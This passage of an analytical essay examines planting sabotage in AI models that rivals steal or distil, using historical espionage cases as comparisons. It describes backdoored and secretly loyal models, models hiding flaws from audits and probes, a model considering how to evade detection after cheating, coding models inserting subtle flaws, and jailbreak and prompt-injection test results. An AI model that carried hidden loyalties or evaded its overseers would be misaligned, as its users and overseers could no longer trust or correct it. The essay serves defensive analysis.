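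The most successful agent was Juan Pujol, a Spaniard who had volunteered to spy for Germany in order to betray it. The British called him Garbo. He and his British case officer invented 27 sub-agents and wrote their reports. In the early hours of 6 June 1944 the British let him warn Germany about the Normandy landings. The warning came too late to be useful, but it made him look well informed. Three days later he reported that Normandy was a diversion and that the main attack would come near Calais, where the Allies had been pretending to assemble an army.

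Germany kept strong forces near Calais for weeks and awarded Pujol the Iron Cross. It is hard to say how many of those troops stayed because of him, since he was telling German commanders what they had expected all along, that the landing would come at Calais.

### When a plant works

The three cases suggest that planting or sabotaging an item works only if the captor wants it, cannot check it fully, and acts on it before the harm shows.

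The targets already wanted what they were given. Line X had a written list of what it wanted, Crypto AG's customers needed ciphers they couldn't design themselves, and Germany was desperate for news of the invasion. Their checks failed for different reasons. A chip can pass every test on arrival and fail later, a weak cipher looks much like a strong one, and Germany had no independent agents in Britain to check the reports against.

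The cases differed most in the timing of the harm. Germany had to act within days and discovered its mistake after a few weeks, when moving the troops could no longer undo the landings. A flawed turbine eventually breaks, and someone may then look for the cause. Crypto AG's machines never broke, and reading a customer's messages left no trace on them, which must be one reason the scheme outlasted the others by decades.

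Seeing how the captor reacted also helped the owner. Britain could correct a story that the Germans doubted. The CIA could do much less of this because it had lost Vetrov.

### Spoiling answers to hinder distillation

AI developers are working on a mild form of sabotage against distillation, which would spoil a model's answers for copiers rather than only hide most of its reasoning. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) says the company is developing safeguards to make its models' outputs less useful to illicit copiers without degrading the service for customers.

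On 8 September 2026 the NSA, CISA and the FBI recommended something similar, advising developers to "subtly alter responses" when they suspect malicious distillation, according to MeriTalk. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that the agencies named six Chinese companies and thought the Chinese government was probably aware of what the companies were doing.

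Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025), in *Antidistillation Sampling*, showed one way to do it. A language model writes one token at a time, choosing each from a list of candidates with different probabilities. The method adds a second consideration to that choice:

score of a token = how likely the teacher finds it + λ × how much training on it would harm a student

The developer doesn't know which student model the copier will train, so they use a small stand-in model to estimate the harm. The number λ (lambda) sets how strongly the method favours harmful tokens, and when it is zero, the teacher writes normally.

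The researchers tested this on school mathematics problems with a teacher of 7 billion weights and a student of 3 billion. The teacher could still solve 70 per cent of the problems while producing answers that left the student worse than if it hadn't trained on them. Making the teacher's choices more random could do the same harm, but only once the teacher's accuracy had fallen to 20 per cent.

An accuracy of 70 per cent understates the harm to honest users, because it counts only final answers. In one published sample, a problem about a painter's sales, the model repeats the word "fiber" several times and says it isn't designed to help with painting charges, then solves the problem correctly. A paying customer wouldn't put up with this for long. A milder setting produced a readable answer with a few slips, such as writing 1000 for 100.

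Later work has tried to keep the text usable. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) argues that a defence should be judged on the fluency of the reasoning as well as the teacher's accuracy. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) alters only a few influential passages, which also makes the tampering harder for the copier to detect. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) rewrites the reasoning instead. On one test of general knowledge, this lowered students' accuracy to about 10 per cent, close to random guessing.

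These results may not hold if a serious copier trains the student further. Companies usually follow distillation with reinforcement learning, in which the student attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) added this step to a test of antidistillation sampling in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*. They used three levels of spoiling, which cut the teacher's performance by 10, 30 and 86 per cent. At the two lower levels, the students performed almost as well as one trained on clean answers and better than one that had skipped distillation. The damage lasted only at the highest level, which left the teacher too poor to be worth copying.

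Javaheri and colleagues think that even a 10 per cent loss would probably be too much for a commercial service. They also found that hiding the reasoning gives less protection than it seems to. After reinforcement learning, students trained with the help of the summaries that Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini show to customers did about as well as students trained on the full reasoning. All the students were small, with 3 billion weights or fewer, so a large company's results might differ. But the damage from spoiled answers would have to be very lasting to survive reinforcement learning, which rewards only correct answers.

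Spoiling also does little against a rival that uses the model to grade answers. Anthropic says DeepSeek had Claude do this and used the grades to train its own model. A grade contains no reasoning to spoil, so the developer could only give wrong grades, which could also harm honest customers who use the model for grading.

### Distilled answers, stolen weights and open models

For distilled answers, the conditions hold only in part. The copiers clearly want the material and can't read it all. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, cites an estimate that the three campaigns Anthropic described yielded 150 to 400 billion tokens. One person reading full time would need almost 4,000 years to read the lower amount. But the copier can test the student as soon as it has been trained, so spoiling that lowers its ability, in mathematics for example, will show up before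 anyone relies on the model.

A hidden behaviour that ordinary tests don't cover would meet the conditions better. R1's political biases passed to a Llama model through R1's answers, so some dispositions can evidently be transferred this way. An owner might also be able to plant a backdoor in a rival state's model through answers sold to customers, but this is speculation.

Planting weights as a weapon against a state is also speculative. No AI operation of this kind is known, so the argument for it relies on the older cases. A stolen model would suit the purpose in some ways, because its captor would want it badly, couldn't detect hidden aims by inspecting billions of weights, and would feel pressure to use it before a freely available model matched it. The owner might train the model to secretly serve the owner's interests, or to make small mistakes when it writes security software.

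The difficulty is getting the thief to take the altered copy. Weiss knew what Line X was looking for, but a developer seldom knows which of its servers an intruder will reach. If the developer leaves the altered copy on a poorly guarded machine, the intruder may wonder why it was so easy to steal. A captor could also ask the stolen copy and the publicly sold version the same questions and compare the answers. An unreleased model is better bait because the captor has no public version to compare it with. But the owner's researchers would be using that model every day, so the owner would have to keep the altered copy carefully separate from the real one.

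If a sabotaged model were released openly, an adversary could download it without having to steal it. The closest precedent is Crypto AG. Foreign armies already adapt free models, as Chinese military researchers did with Llama, so a state that persuaded a developer to hide something in such a model could reach users who would never buy from that state. But Crypto AG could sell strong machines to one country and weak ones to another, while everybody who downloads a model gets the same file. The hidden behaviour would have to be triggered by the kind of work the target gave the model. Researchers around the world could also examine the file for as long as they liked. This too is speculation, since the possible example, R1's worse code for Tibetan customers, may well have been an accident.

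### The case against planting

A developer that alters answers for suspected copiers may harm its own customers first, because copiers are rare and it has to identify them. Suppose one account in a thousand belongs to a copier, and the developer's software catches 99 per cent of copiers while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of honest accounts. It would then flag about ten honest customers for every copier. Those customers could complain or go elsewhere if they were refused an answer, but they may use a subtly worse one to build a bridge or treat a patient.

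Better detection wouldn't entirely solve this. Anthropic found a network of more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts that mixed distillation with unrelated customers' requests. Some of those customers presumably just wanted to use Claude in a country where Anthropic doesn't sell it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a paper from the leading developers' industry body, acknowledges that it is hard to discourage this kind of copying without discouraging legitimate use.

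A planted flaw can also harm the saboteur's own country indirectly. CNAS points out that once one Chinese developer has absorbed abilities from an American model, others can freely distil them from the Chinese one. Flaws could spread the same way. American companies use many Chinese open-weight models, so a flaw that an American developer planted in a rival's training data could end up in an American company's software.

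A narrower defence, refusing questions on one subject, avoids some of these problems. Anthropic's Fable 5 refuses cybersecurity questions, and Javaheri and colleagues mention a report that this foiled a rival's attempt to copy its hacking skills. Customers lose that help, but they know it is being withheld.

A secret plant may also be discovered. The Crypto AG operation lasted for decades partly because few people knew about it, but a large AI company has thousands of employees, some of whom would object or talk. If the plant were exposed, foreign customers would have good reason to doubt everything else the company sold. Switzerland hadn't run the Crypto AG operation but still had to explain it. The Swiss Parliament (2020) criticised the country's intelligence service for playing down the affair and failing to recognise its political importance.

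A captor that finds one backdoor learns where to look for the next and will more carefully test any system it steals later. The owner may therefore be able to use its best technique only once, which is a reason to save it for a war or not use it at all.

### What suspicion does by itself

Weiss expected his plan to work even if the KGB found out about it, which he thought was rare for an espionage operation. He wrote that the Soviets were "a suspicious lot" and would probably start rejecting everything Line X collected, including the genuine items.

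The same reasoning applies to a stolen model. Let q be the probability, in the captor's judgement, that the owner has planted it. Let V be what the captor gains by using a genuine model and L what it loses by using a planted one. Using the model is worthwhile only if

(1 − q) × V > q × L, or q < V / (V + L)

| Loss from a planted model, compared with the gain from a genuine one | Suspicion at which the captor should leave it alone |
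|---|---|
| Equal | 50 per cent |
| 4 times as large | 20 per cent |
| 9 times as large | 10 per cent |
| 99 times as large | 1 per cent |

A captor can tolerate a lot of doubt about whether the model was sabotaged if it only wants to translate newspapers, a use near the top of the table. Writing software for its missile forces is near the bottom, and the captor should not let the model do this if it sees even a one in a hundred chance of sabotage. Suspicion therefore rules out the most valuable uses first, even if the owner never altered the model.

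Testing can lower q, but it uses up the captor's lead over free models. Four more months of testing would cut a useful lead of five months to one month.

An owner can create some of this doubt with little effort. The September advisory did so, intentionally or not, because Chinese developers can read it and now know that American companies may be altering their models' answers. Its effect will be limited if the copiers find that their models keep improving. Iran's continued purchases from Crypto AG also suggest that a buyer without a good alternative may keep using a system it suspects.

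Suspicion can also fall on an ally. In 1985, when material from the Farewell documents surfaced in France, Mitterrand came to believe that Vetrov had been a CIA plant, meant to test whether France would share what it had. Weiss says Mitterrand was wrong. The documents had by then helped to break up Line X in Europe, but Mitterrand still dismissed Yves Bonnet, the head of the French service.

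## Deciding whether to rely on an acquired system

Whoever acquires a working copy of a rival's model still has to decide what to let it do. Intelligence services have long faced a similar decision about defectors and other sources. They try to establish a person's bona fides, meaning whether he is what he claims to be. The CIA has made serious mistakes in both directions. It held a genuine Soviet defector for more than three years because it thought he was a plant, and decades later it relied on an Iraqi source who had invented his story.

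### Nosenko, a genuine defector whom the CIA imprisoned

In December 1961 Anatoliy Golitsyn, a mid-level KGB officer, defected to the CIA in Helsinki. He predicted that the KGB would send false defectors to discredit him, according to *Yuriy Ivanovich Nosenko* (Combs, 1997), a memo for the board that reviewed records on President Kennedy's assassination. After that warning, the next KGB officer to defect was bound to look suspicious.

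That officer was Yuri Nosenko. In June 1962 he approached the Americans in Geneva and asked for about $250 to replace missing money. In return he identified a KGB spy in the British Admiralty. He defected early in 1964 and said he had handled the KGB's case on Lee Harvey Oswald, Kennedy's assassin, who had lived in the Soviet Union. He said the KGB had never recruited Oswald. American officials badly needed to know whether they could believe him.

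James Angleton, the CIA's head of counterintelligence, believed that the Soviet defector Yuri Nosenko was a KGB plant. *James J. Angleton, Anatoliy Golitsyn, and the "Monster Plot"* (Royden, 2011) traces his thinking partly to wartime London, where he had seen Britain's Double-Cross system fool the Germans. Angleton also had a personal reason to fear deception, since Kim Philby, a close contact of his in Washington, had turned out to be a Soviet agent. He and Golitsyn, an earlier defector, reasoned that a Soviet agent inside the CIA must have told the KGB about Nosenko's first approach, and that the KGB would have let Nosenko travel again only if he was working for it. But nobody had found such an agent. When other Soviet sources vouched for Nosenko, Angleton's camp concluded that they must be plants too.

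In April 1964 the CIA gave Nosenko a lie-detector test. The examiner later said that his superiors had told him Nosenko was a plant and that the test was meant to break his story. The CIA then confined Nosenko, and from August 1965 to October 1967 it kept him in almost total isolation. He had lied about his rank and some other minor matters. Other apparent lies turned out to be bad translations.

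Leonard McCoy, a CIA reports officer, protested in December 1965 and eventually wrote to the agency's director. In October 1967 the CIA's Office of Security took over the case and ended Nosenko's solitary confinement. The office ran its own tests and found him substantially truthful. The FBI agreed in September 1968, and a month later the office formally concluded that he was genuine. Nosenko had supplied information on some 2,000 KGB officers and 300 of their agents or contacts.

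Others besides Nosenko suffered. Golitsyn named five CIA employees as Soviet agents and said there might be 30. He was right about one, who had left the agency by the time investigators identified him. The CIA pressed another officer, Peter Karlow, to resign, and Congress later compensated him. Royden reports that officers serving at the time thought Angleton's suspicions had paralysed work against the Soviet Union. A CIA study found that such suspicion had held back the recruitment of new sources and led officers to doubt information from "tainted" sources even when they could have confirmed it.

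Some of those involved never accepted the clearance. Tennent Bagley, who was responsible for the case from 1962 to 1967, told Congress that the CIA's account had misled it (Bagley (1978), in *Prepared Testimony of Mr. Tennent H. Bagley*). He later argued in a book that Nosenko had been a plant. A review of that book in The Washington Times (2007) points to the best public rebuttal, by the CIA officer Richards Heuer, who had access to the whole file and counted leads to some 238 Americans. Heuer's side has the better case, because other people could follow up those leads without trusting Nosenko. Bagley's side could reply that the KGB sacrificed some real agents to make its plant convincing, but the KGB would have had to sacrifice a great many.

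### Curveball, a fabricator whom the CIA believed

In 2000 an Iraqi chemical engineer living in Germany began telling German intelligence that Iraq had built mobile factories to make biological weapons. The Americans called him Curveball. The Germans passed his claims to the American Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which sent out almost 100 reports of them in less than two years. In October 2002 an American intelligence estimate that relied mainly on Curveball stated with high confidence that Iraq had biological weapons. Colin Powell, the Secretary of State, repeated his claims at the United Nations in February 2003, six weeks before the invasion of Iraq.

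After the invasion, investigators found no mobile weapons factories. Two suspicious trailers turned out to be for making hydrogen. In May 2004 the CIA formally declared Curveball's reporting a fabrication.

Almost nobody had vetted him. The DIA's human intelligence branch thought its job was only to pass on his reports, and left analysts to judge whether they were true. The analysts found the reports detailed and technically sound, and American contractors confirmed that the design he described would work. The estimate therefore called him "credible". The analysts meant that his story was technically possible, but a policymaker would naturally have read the word as a judgement that he was reliable.

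According to the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, only one American had met Curveball, and that official had doubts about him. The German service refused to certify his information or let the CIA see the original transcripts. German officials later told the Los Angeles Times (*How U.S. Fell Under the Spell of 'Curveball'*) they had warned the Americans that he never claimed to have made germ weapons or seen anyone else make them.

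In 2001 two foreign services also noticed that pictures of one site showed a wall across the route that the mobile factories supposedly took. The CIA's analysts set this aside and kept believing Curveball's bad information, partly because they thought Iraq might have put up a temporary wall to deceive them. Anyone who assumes a sufficiently clever enemy can explain away nearly any evidence. Angleton had done this when he dismissed good information from Nosenko as part of a Soviet deception.

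Investigators resolved each case with a check that didn't depend on the source's honesty, such as following up Nosenko's leads or examining the trailers. Beria, who suspected his British agents of passing on disinformation, also got reliable answers this way when Soviet scientists repeated the American measurements.

### Graves's case for AI counterintelligence

Graves argued in June 2026 that AI in intelligence work is a counterintelligence problem as well as a technical one. She was writing about models that American agencies choose to use, but the problem is more acute with a model taken from an adversary. In April 2026 Michael Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, said that within a couple of years AI co-workers would help the agency's analysts draft key judgments. A model that helps draft those judgments would influence what the president reads.

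She sees a counterintelligence problem when a system has trusted access, some discretion and real influence over what an institution believes, and its workings are hard to inspect. She treats other faults separately, classing a model's invented facts as an accuracy problem and a break-in by an outsider as a computer security problem.

People in that position have done enormous damage. Robert Hanssen worked in FBI counterintelligence while he spied for Moscow, and the bureau caught him only after it obtained evidence from a Russian source. Aldrich Ames, a Soviet spy in the CIA, passed lie-detector tests while living far beyond his visible income. Both men understood the checks meant to catch them. Philby, as MI6's chief liaison officer in Washington, had influence and could also see which sources the British and Americans trusted and which suspicions were forming.

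Graves also cites the Yom Kippur War of 1973 as an intelligence failure that didn't require a spy. Israeli intelligence had reports of Egyptian and Syrian preparations, but it assumed that Egypt wouldn't attack until it could match Israel in the air and that Syria wouldn't attack alone. Reports that didn't fit these assumptions seemed unimportant to it. An AI model that ranks and summarises reports could have the same effect if it learned a similar assumption in training, whether or not anyone had planted it.

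Graves proposes that an officer inside the agency track which data each model has used, which reports it has helped to write, and whether it behaves differently when the stakes are high. The agency would also vet each model again periodically, as it does its human staff. This is sensible, but the officer could repeat Angleton's mistake, since someone whose job is to find disloyalty will tend to see it in ordinary errors. Graves expects most anomalies to have innocent explanations. An agency that adopted her plan would do well to have someone outside the counterintelligence office review its findings. Royden similarly concludes from Angleton's career that no counterintelligence officer should have unlimited authority.

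### What a captor can do with a model but not with a defector

Graves accepts that models differ from people in ways that help the investigator. The CIA could question only one Nosenko, and he remembered every earlier session. By 1967 he had faced years of hostile questioning, which must have affected how he answered. A captor can start a fresh copy of a model for each question, with no memory of earlier ones. It can also ask the same question a thousand times and change only one detail, such as which country would benefit from the answer.

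The captor can pause a model partway through a task, or keep an untouched copy and return to it years later with better tests. It can also examine the model's internal activity. Anthropic has developed natural language autoencoders, which turn some of this activity into readable text. Graves reports that their output suggested two Claude models thought they were being tested more often than they said so in their answers. In another case, a model that had cheated on a training task was considering, in its internal activity, how to avoid detection.

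These translations are partial and may be wrong. Anthropic built the method for its own models, so a captor would have to adapt it to a stolen one. But even an imperfect view of what happens inside the model gives investigators something to compare with its answers. Nosenko's interrogators had only his words and his lie-detector charts, and they misread the charts.

Copying also increases the harm a mistake can do. Philby could work in only one office at a time, but a captor could install a planted model in every ministry. All the copies would have the same hidden disposition, so comparing their answers wouldn't reveal it.

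A model is also harder to judge by its record. Mulligan (2026) argues in *Espionage in Our AI Future* that the ability to test a source's reliability over time will matter more as AI makes false information easier to produce. A long, accurate record is good evidence that a source is not a careless fabricator, who would eventually contradict himself. It is weaker evidence that the source is not a deliberate plant. Britain's double agents, for example, sent Germany accurate reports for years to earn its trust. Similarly, a million correct translations show that a stolen model can translate, but they don't rule out that the adversary planted it.

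### Testing from outside and from inside

Black-box testers give a model inputs and examine its outputs, as a customer would. This works well for finding faults that appear often, or on subjects the testers think to try. CrowdStrike used such a test to find that DeepSeek-R1 wrote less secure code when the prompt mentioned Tibet. But testers can't try every input, so they will miss a disposition that appears only in a kind of situation they never create.

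White-box testing uses the model's weights and the numbers that pass between its layers as it works. One tool is a probe, a simple formula that learns to tell two kinds of internal activity apart, such as the numbers recorded while the model behaves well and those recorded while it behaves badly. Another is a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks the activity down into thousands of features, many of which correspond to a recognisable idea. If a feature for deception were active while the model wrote an innocent-looking report, testers would have reason to investigate further, though the feature might be active only because the report is about deception.

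A captor's access depends on how it acquired the system. If it stole the weights or copied them from a captured drone, it can use both kinds of test. If it only bought answers through customer accounts, it can't look inside the original, only inside the student model it trained on those answers. A captor that has the weights usually lacks the training data, which is a serious disadvantage.

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Samuel Marks and colleagues, demonstrates this most clearly. The researchers trained a language model to pursue a hidden aim, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it without telling them the aim or how the model had acquired it. The aim was to get high scores from reward models, which automatically score a model's answers during training. The researchers first had the model read invented documents about flaws in reward models,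 including a claim that they gave recipes higher scores for containing chocolate. They then rewarded the model for exploiting some of these flaws. It also exploited others that it had only read about, which suggested it had learned a general aim as well as a set of habits.

Three teams had the weights and the training data, and all three found the aim, using methods that included sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and unusual prompts. The fourth team could only send questions to the model, and failed. This is only partly encouraging for a captor with the weights. The successful teams could search the documents used to train the aim into the model, which a thief would rarely have. The teams also knew there was something to find, whereas a captor may be examining a sound model. And four teams auditing one model is too small a sample to show how often such audits succeed.

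Lamerton and Roger found that black-box tests rarely revealed the secret loyalty they had trained into their models unless the testers knew whom it served. A captor knows whose model it took, so the owner is the obvious suspect, and testing should begin with situations in which the owner's interests are at stake. But the model could be loyal to someone else, such as an executive at the company or a third country that had tampered with the training data.

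### What the American evaluations of Chinese models cover

The most detailed government tests of a rival's models come from CAISI, the American government's testing centre, which compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones in September 2025. It gave AI agents ordinary tasks and hid malicious instructions in the material they had to read. Agents running on DeepSeek's R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely to follow those instructions as agents running on the American models. When testers used a common method of getting round safeguards, R1-0528 complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many misleading Chinese government narratives as the American ones.

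These figures are useful to someone choosing a model, but they don't measure its loyalty, which is the captor's concern. An agent that obeys hidden instructions will obey anyone's, so that result is evidence of poor security, which an adversary could exploit, but not of loyalty. A captor that wants a model without safeguards may even see the 94 per cent result as an advantage. The narratives are more relevant to loyalty, but a model can repeat a government's views without working for it. The published findings don't report a search for planted backdoors, so they aren't evidence of whether DeepSeek planted one.

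CAISI was also in an awkward position as a judge because it is part of the Commerce Department. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented its results as proof that American AI was ahead and that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. The measurements may still be right, but this is a good reason to want someone else to repeat them, which anyone with enough computing power can do because the weights are public.

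CAISI later tested Kimi K2 Thinking, a predecessor of Kimi K3, and found it heavily censored in Chinese but much less so in English. A captor that tested only in its own language could miss this kind of bias. The centre's 2026 findings on DeepSeek V4 Pro and on GLM-5.2's hacking skills concern ability. A model that does very well on tests of ability may still be planted, because a good plant would have to do well on them for the captor to use it.

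### What a clean test result is worth

Suppose a captor thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the owner planted the model it stole, and its test wrongly flags 5 per cent of genuine models. How much should it be reassured if the test finds nothing?

It helps to imagine 1,000 such models, of which 100 are planted and 900 genuine. A test that catches 30 per cent of planted models misses 70 of them. It also clears 855 of the genuine ones. The captor therefore sees 925 clean results, and 70 of those models, or 7.6 per cent, are planted. A test that catches 95 per cent misses only five, so five of 860 cleared models are planted, or 0.6 per cent. In general,

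chance of planting after a clean result = p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

where p is the chance before the test, d is the share of planted models that the test catches, and f is the share of genuine models on which it raises a false alarm.

Whether a 7.6 per cent chance that the model is planted is low enough depends on the use. If the loss from misplaced trust (L) would be 20 times the gain from sound use (V), reliance is worthwhile only if that chance is below V / (V + L), which is 1/21, or about 4.8 per cent. The chance is still above this limit after a model passes the weak test, but well below it after the strong one. Under these assumptions, a test has to catch at least 57 per cent of planted models to make reliance worthwhile.

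| Chance of planting before the test | After a clean result, if the test catches 30 per cent | If it catches 95 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 2 per cent | 1.5 per cent | 0.1 per cent |
| 10 per cent | 7.6 per cent | 0.6 per cent |
| 30 per cent | 24 per cent | 2.2 per cent |
| 50 per cent | 42 per cent | 5.0 per cent |

The bottom row is roughly Angleton's position. Someone who starts out thinking a plant is as likely as not will still be slightly above the limit after a clean result from an excellent test. In the top row, the captor was below the limit before it tested anything. So the starting estimate matters a great deal, but there is very little to base it on, because no planted AI model is publicly known.

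The captor needs to treat alarms with the same care. The weak test would flag 30 planted models and 45 genuine ones, so if the captor discarded every flagged model, 60 per cent of those it discarded would be genuine. With the strong test, nearly a third would be. The captor can instead respond to an alarm by running a different kind of test, and meanwhile use the model only for work where a mistake would do no more harm than success would do good.

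Several weak tests might replace a strong one if they are independent. If a model passed three independent tests that each catch 30 per cent of plants, the probability that it is a plant would fall from 10 per cent to 4.3 per cent, just under the limit. About one genuine model in seven would fail at least one of the tests. But tests that all consist of asking the model questions are hardly independent, because a plant that escapes one will probably escape the others. Combining a white-box test with a black-box one should work better, because the two can fail for different reasons.

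The least reliable number in the calculation is d, because researchers can measure how many planted models a test catches only by planting some themselves, as Marks and colleagues did. A foreign intelligence service may use methods that the researchers haven't thought of, and it has good reason to try its plant against published tests first. A test that catches 95 per cent of laboratory plants might therefore catch a much smaller share of real ones. It would be safer to repeat the calculation with a much lower value of d and see whether the decision changes.

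### Whether retraining removes a hidden disposition

Retraining the model may not spare a captor this uncertainty, because a hidden loyalty is harder to target than a refusal. Fine-tuning removes refusals quite easily, but the captor can see those and train against them. If nobody has observed a disposition, the captor doesn't know which situations to train on or what to correct.

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues planted backdoors in language models and tested whether the usual kinds of safety training, including training on examples designed to provoke bad behaviour, would remove them. The backdoors could survive. In some cases the training hid a backdoor instead of removing it, so the model looked safer than it was. Researchers later found that simple probes of a model's internal activity could detect backdoors of this type, but it is unclear whether probes would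 detect a backdoor designed to evade them.

Ordinary further training sometimes helps. When Souly and colleagues trained a poisoned model on clean text, its backdoor slowly weakened. If retraining removed half of all planted dispositions, the 7.6 per cent left by the weak test would fall to about 3.8 per cent, which is below the limit. But the captor cannot tell whether retraining has worked on its own model. Repeating the test may not settle this, because a model trained on material like that used in a test will tend to pass it.

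Retraining also takes chips and months, can damage useful abilities, and uses up the lead over free models that made the theft worthwhile. It is therefore a poor substitute for finding a specific fault. A captor that finds one should try to train it out, then check whether it remains by running new tests and examining the model's internals.

The most thorough remedy is for the captor to train a new model from scratch on its own data, taking only the methods from the owner, so that no disposition in the stolen weights carries over. The captor would need a large cluster and a research team, and would lose the advantage of having a ready-made model. Using the stolen model to write the training data would be cheaper, but political bias has passed from R1 to another model through training data that R1 wrote, so the captor would have to check the data.

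### Ranking the uses

Banerjee and Aarne conclude that it may never be possible to be certain of a model's integrity, and recommend monitoring what the model does and blocking harmful actions. The calculation supports this approach. Suppose that monitoring and human review would prevent three quarters of the damage from a planted model. The loss would then fall from 20 times the gain to five times, and relying on the model would be worthwhile if the chance that it was planted were below 16.7 per cent. The captor with the weak test, who faces a 7.6 per cent chance, could then rely on the model. For many uses, it will be easier to check the model's output than to build a test that catches 95 per cent of planted models.

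How well this works depends on how easily someone can spot a wrong output. The table ranks uses on that basis, from safest to most dangerous.

| Use | How the captor can check the output | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Studying the model on an isolated machine | Nothing depends on the answers being true | The model may understate what the owner's systems can do |
| Solving problems whose answers can be verified | A separate program checks a proof, or a test network shows whether an attack works | The model may withhold its best solutions |
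| Translating or sorting public material | A second system or a linguist repeats a sample | Rare, targeted errors fall outside the sample |
| Writing software | Reviewers and automatic tests look for flaws | A subtle flaw passes for an ordinary mistake |
| Selecting and summarising secret reports | Staff read a random sample of the originals | Nobody misses a report they never saw |
| Drafting intelligence judgments | Analysts reach their own view first and compare | The truth may emerge years later, or never |
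| Commanding weapons | Simulations and trials beforehand | The first real failure may be irreversible |

Studying the system comes first because it requires no trust in the model, only an isolated machine with nothing valuable on it. Using the model to solve problems with verifiable answers is nearly as safe. If it produces a mathematical proof and a separate program confirms every step, the proof is correct regardless of the model's loyalties.

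Software belongs in the middle because reviewers catch crude faults more easily than subtle ones. The computer chips in the Farewell operation passed inspection on arrival and failed later, and code with a planted flaw could do the same. Banerjee and Aarne describe a possible attack in which a coding model adds no more flaws than such models normally produce, so counting the flaws would not reveal the attack. A captor could reasonably use the model for a ministry's website but not for missile software.

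The model is much harder to check once it chooses what people see. An analyst can question a false statement in a summary, but can't tell from the summary that a report was left out. Checking for omissions means reading the originals, which is the work the model was meant to save. A service could have people read one report in twenty, chosen at random. That would reveal a model that often dropped important reports, but probably not one that dropped a single warning before an invasion.

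Using the system to draft judgments is worse still, because there may be no correct answer to check them against. Two competent analysts can disagree about whether a rival is preparing for war, so if a model consistently leaned slightly towards reassurance, its drafts would look like the work of a cautious colleague. Banerjee and Aarne mention the possibility of a model that systematically underestimates an adversary's abilities. Here, the adversary would be the country that built the model.

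A captor might reasonably reuse a simple homing system after testing it with its own and the enemy's equipment. A missile that turns away from its target fails visibly, and a drone's model does a narrow job that engineers can test in thousands of simulated flights. These are fair reasons to rank simple homing systems above judgments, but tests could miss sabotage. Banerjee and Aarne warn that someone could train a military system to spare targets that carry a particular visual mark. The captor might discover this only in battle, when every copy failed at once. A general-purpose model in command of many weapons would be much harder to test, and its mistakes could kill people before anyone could intervene.

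A captor can move a model up or down this list as evidence accumulates, but it should keep track of what the model has already seen and worked on. Royden's advice that no defector should see more of an organisation's information than he brought with him is a good starting point for limiting access. Graves recommends keeping records that show which judgments to reopen if a model later proves unreliable. The Iraq estimate shows why such records matter. In May 2002 the DIA warned that another Iraqi source on mobile weapons laboratories was a fabricator, but it didn't recall his report, and his claim appeared in the estimate five months later.

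## Effects on the balance between states

A state that uses a stolen model narrows its rival's lead, and the rival may not know why. Analysts disagree about whether this brings the two states closer to conflict. Some expect theft to make both sides hurry. Others think that states with similar AI would deter each other, as the nuclear powers did, or that the threat of spying and sabotage would stop either from trying to dominate.

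### Why theft might make conflict more likely

The argument that theft is destabilising runs roughly as follows:

1. A developer in the lead can hold back a dangerous model for about as long as its lead lasts.
2. Theft shortens that lead at once.
3. A government whose lead shrinks will press its developers to hurry.
4. The thief runs the model without the owner's filters and can train away its refusals.
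5. Two hurried states with poorly controlled systems are more likely to have an accident, or to mistake one for an attack.

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three co-authors, illustrates these steps in a fictional story written as a forecast. In the story, an American company called OpenBrain starts three to nine months ahead of its rivals. In February 2027 China steals the weights of Agent-2, a model that OpenBrain uses to speed up its own research. OpenBrain notices the transfer and tells the White House, and the president authorises cyberattacks on the Chinese developer, DeepCent. The attacks do little damage because DeepCent has moved much of its computing to a well-protected site. Both countries then reposition forces around Taiwan.

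The reduced US lead matters most later in the story, when OpenBrain's researchers find signs that a newer model is working against them. China is only about two months behind, so a longer pause could end the US lead. In one ending, officials carry on and the AI eventually kills nearly everyone. In the other, they slow down and protect the lead by giving OpenBrain most of its American competitors' computing power.

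A story like this can show how the steps might fit together, but it isn't evidence that they would. *AI 2027* calls a second theft a toss-up and leaves it out, partly because the government could help OpenBrain tighten security and partly because a China only two or three months behind had less to gain. In AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, a related scenario, China also steals Agent-2, but DeepCent is more than six months behind and China has spies in every leading American AI company. Both scenarios assume the theft of Agent-2.

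In early 2026, two of its authors graded *AI 2027*'s predictions for 2025. They found that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, while most qualitative predictions were on track. If that pace continued, a model like Agent-2 would arrive about a year late, in early 2028. The grading was about how fast AI improves, so it can't settle whether China would steal such a model or how Washington would respond.

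The claim that a shrinking lead makes governments hurry seems the least certain step. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told the UN Security Council in September 2026 that his company had slowed its development before and would do so again. Its competitors were close behind at the time. But a company that pauses to repair its safeguards is in a different position from a government that must let a rival overtake it. Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It* recounts how Washington and Beijing both rejected a call by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for American companies to pace their progress.

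The state that steals the model may also be more careful than the argument assumes. If it suspects that the owner planted the model, it has reason to keep the model away from weapons and secret networks, whatever it does about the model's refusals.

### Theodore Hall's reason for passing atomic secrets

The opposite argument is that theft can reduce the danger of a monopoly. A state that alone has a decisive weapon may use it or threaten to. It is less likely to do so if its rival can retaliate in kind, and theft gives the rival that ability sooner.

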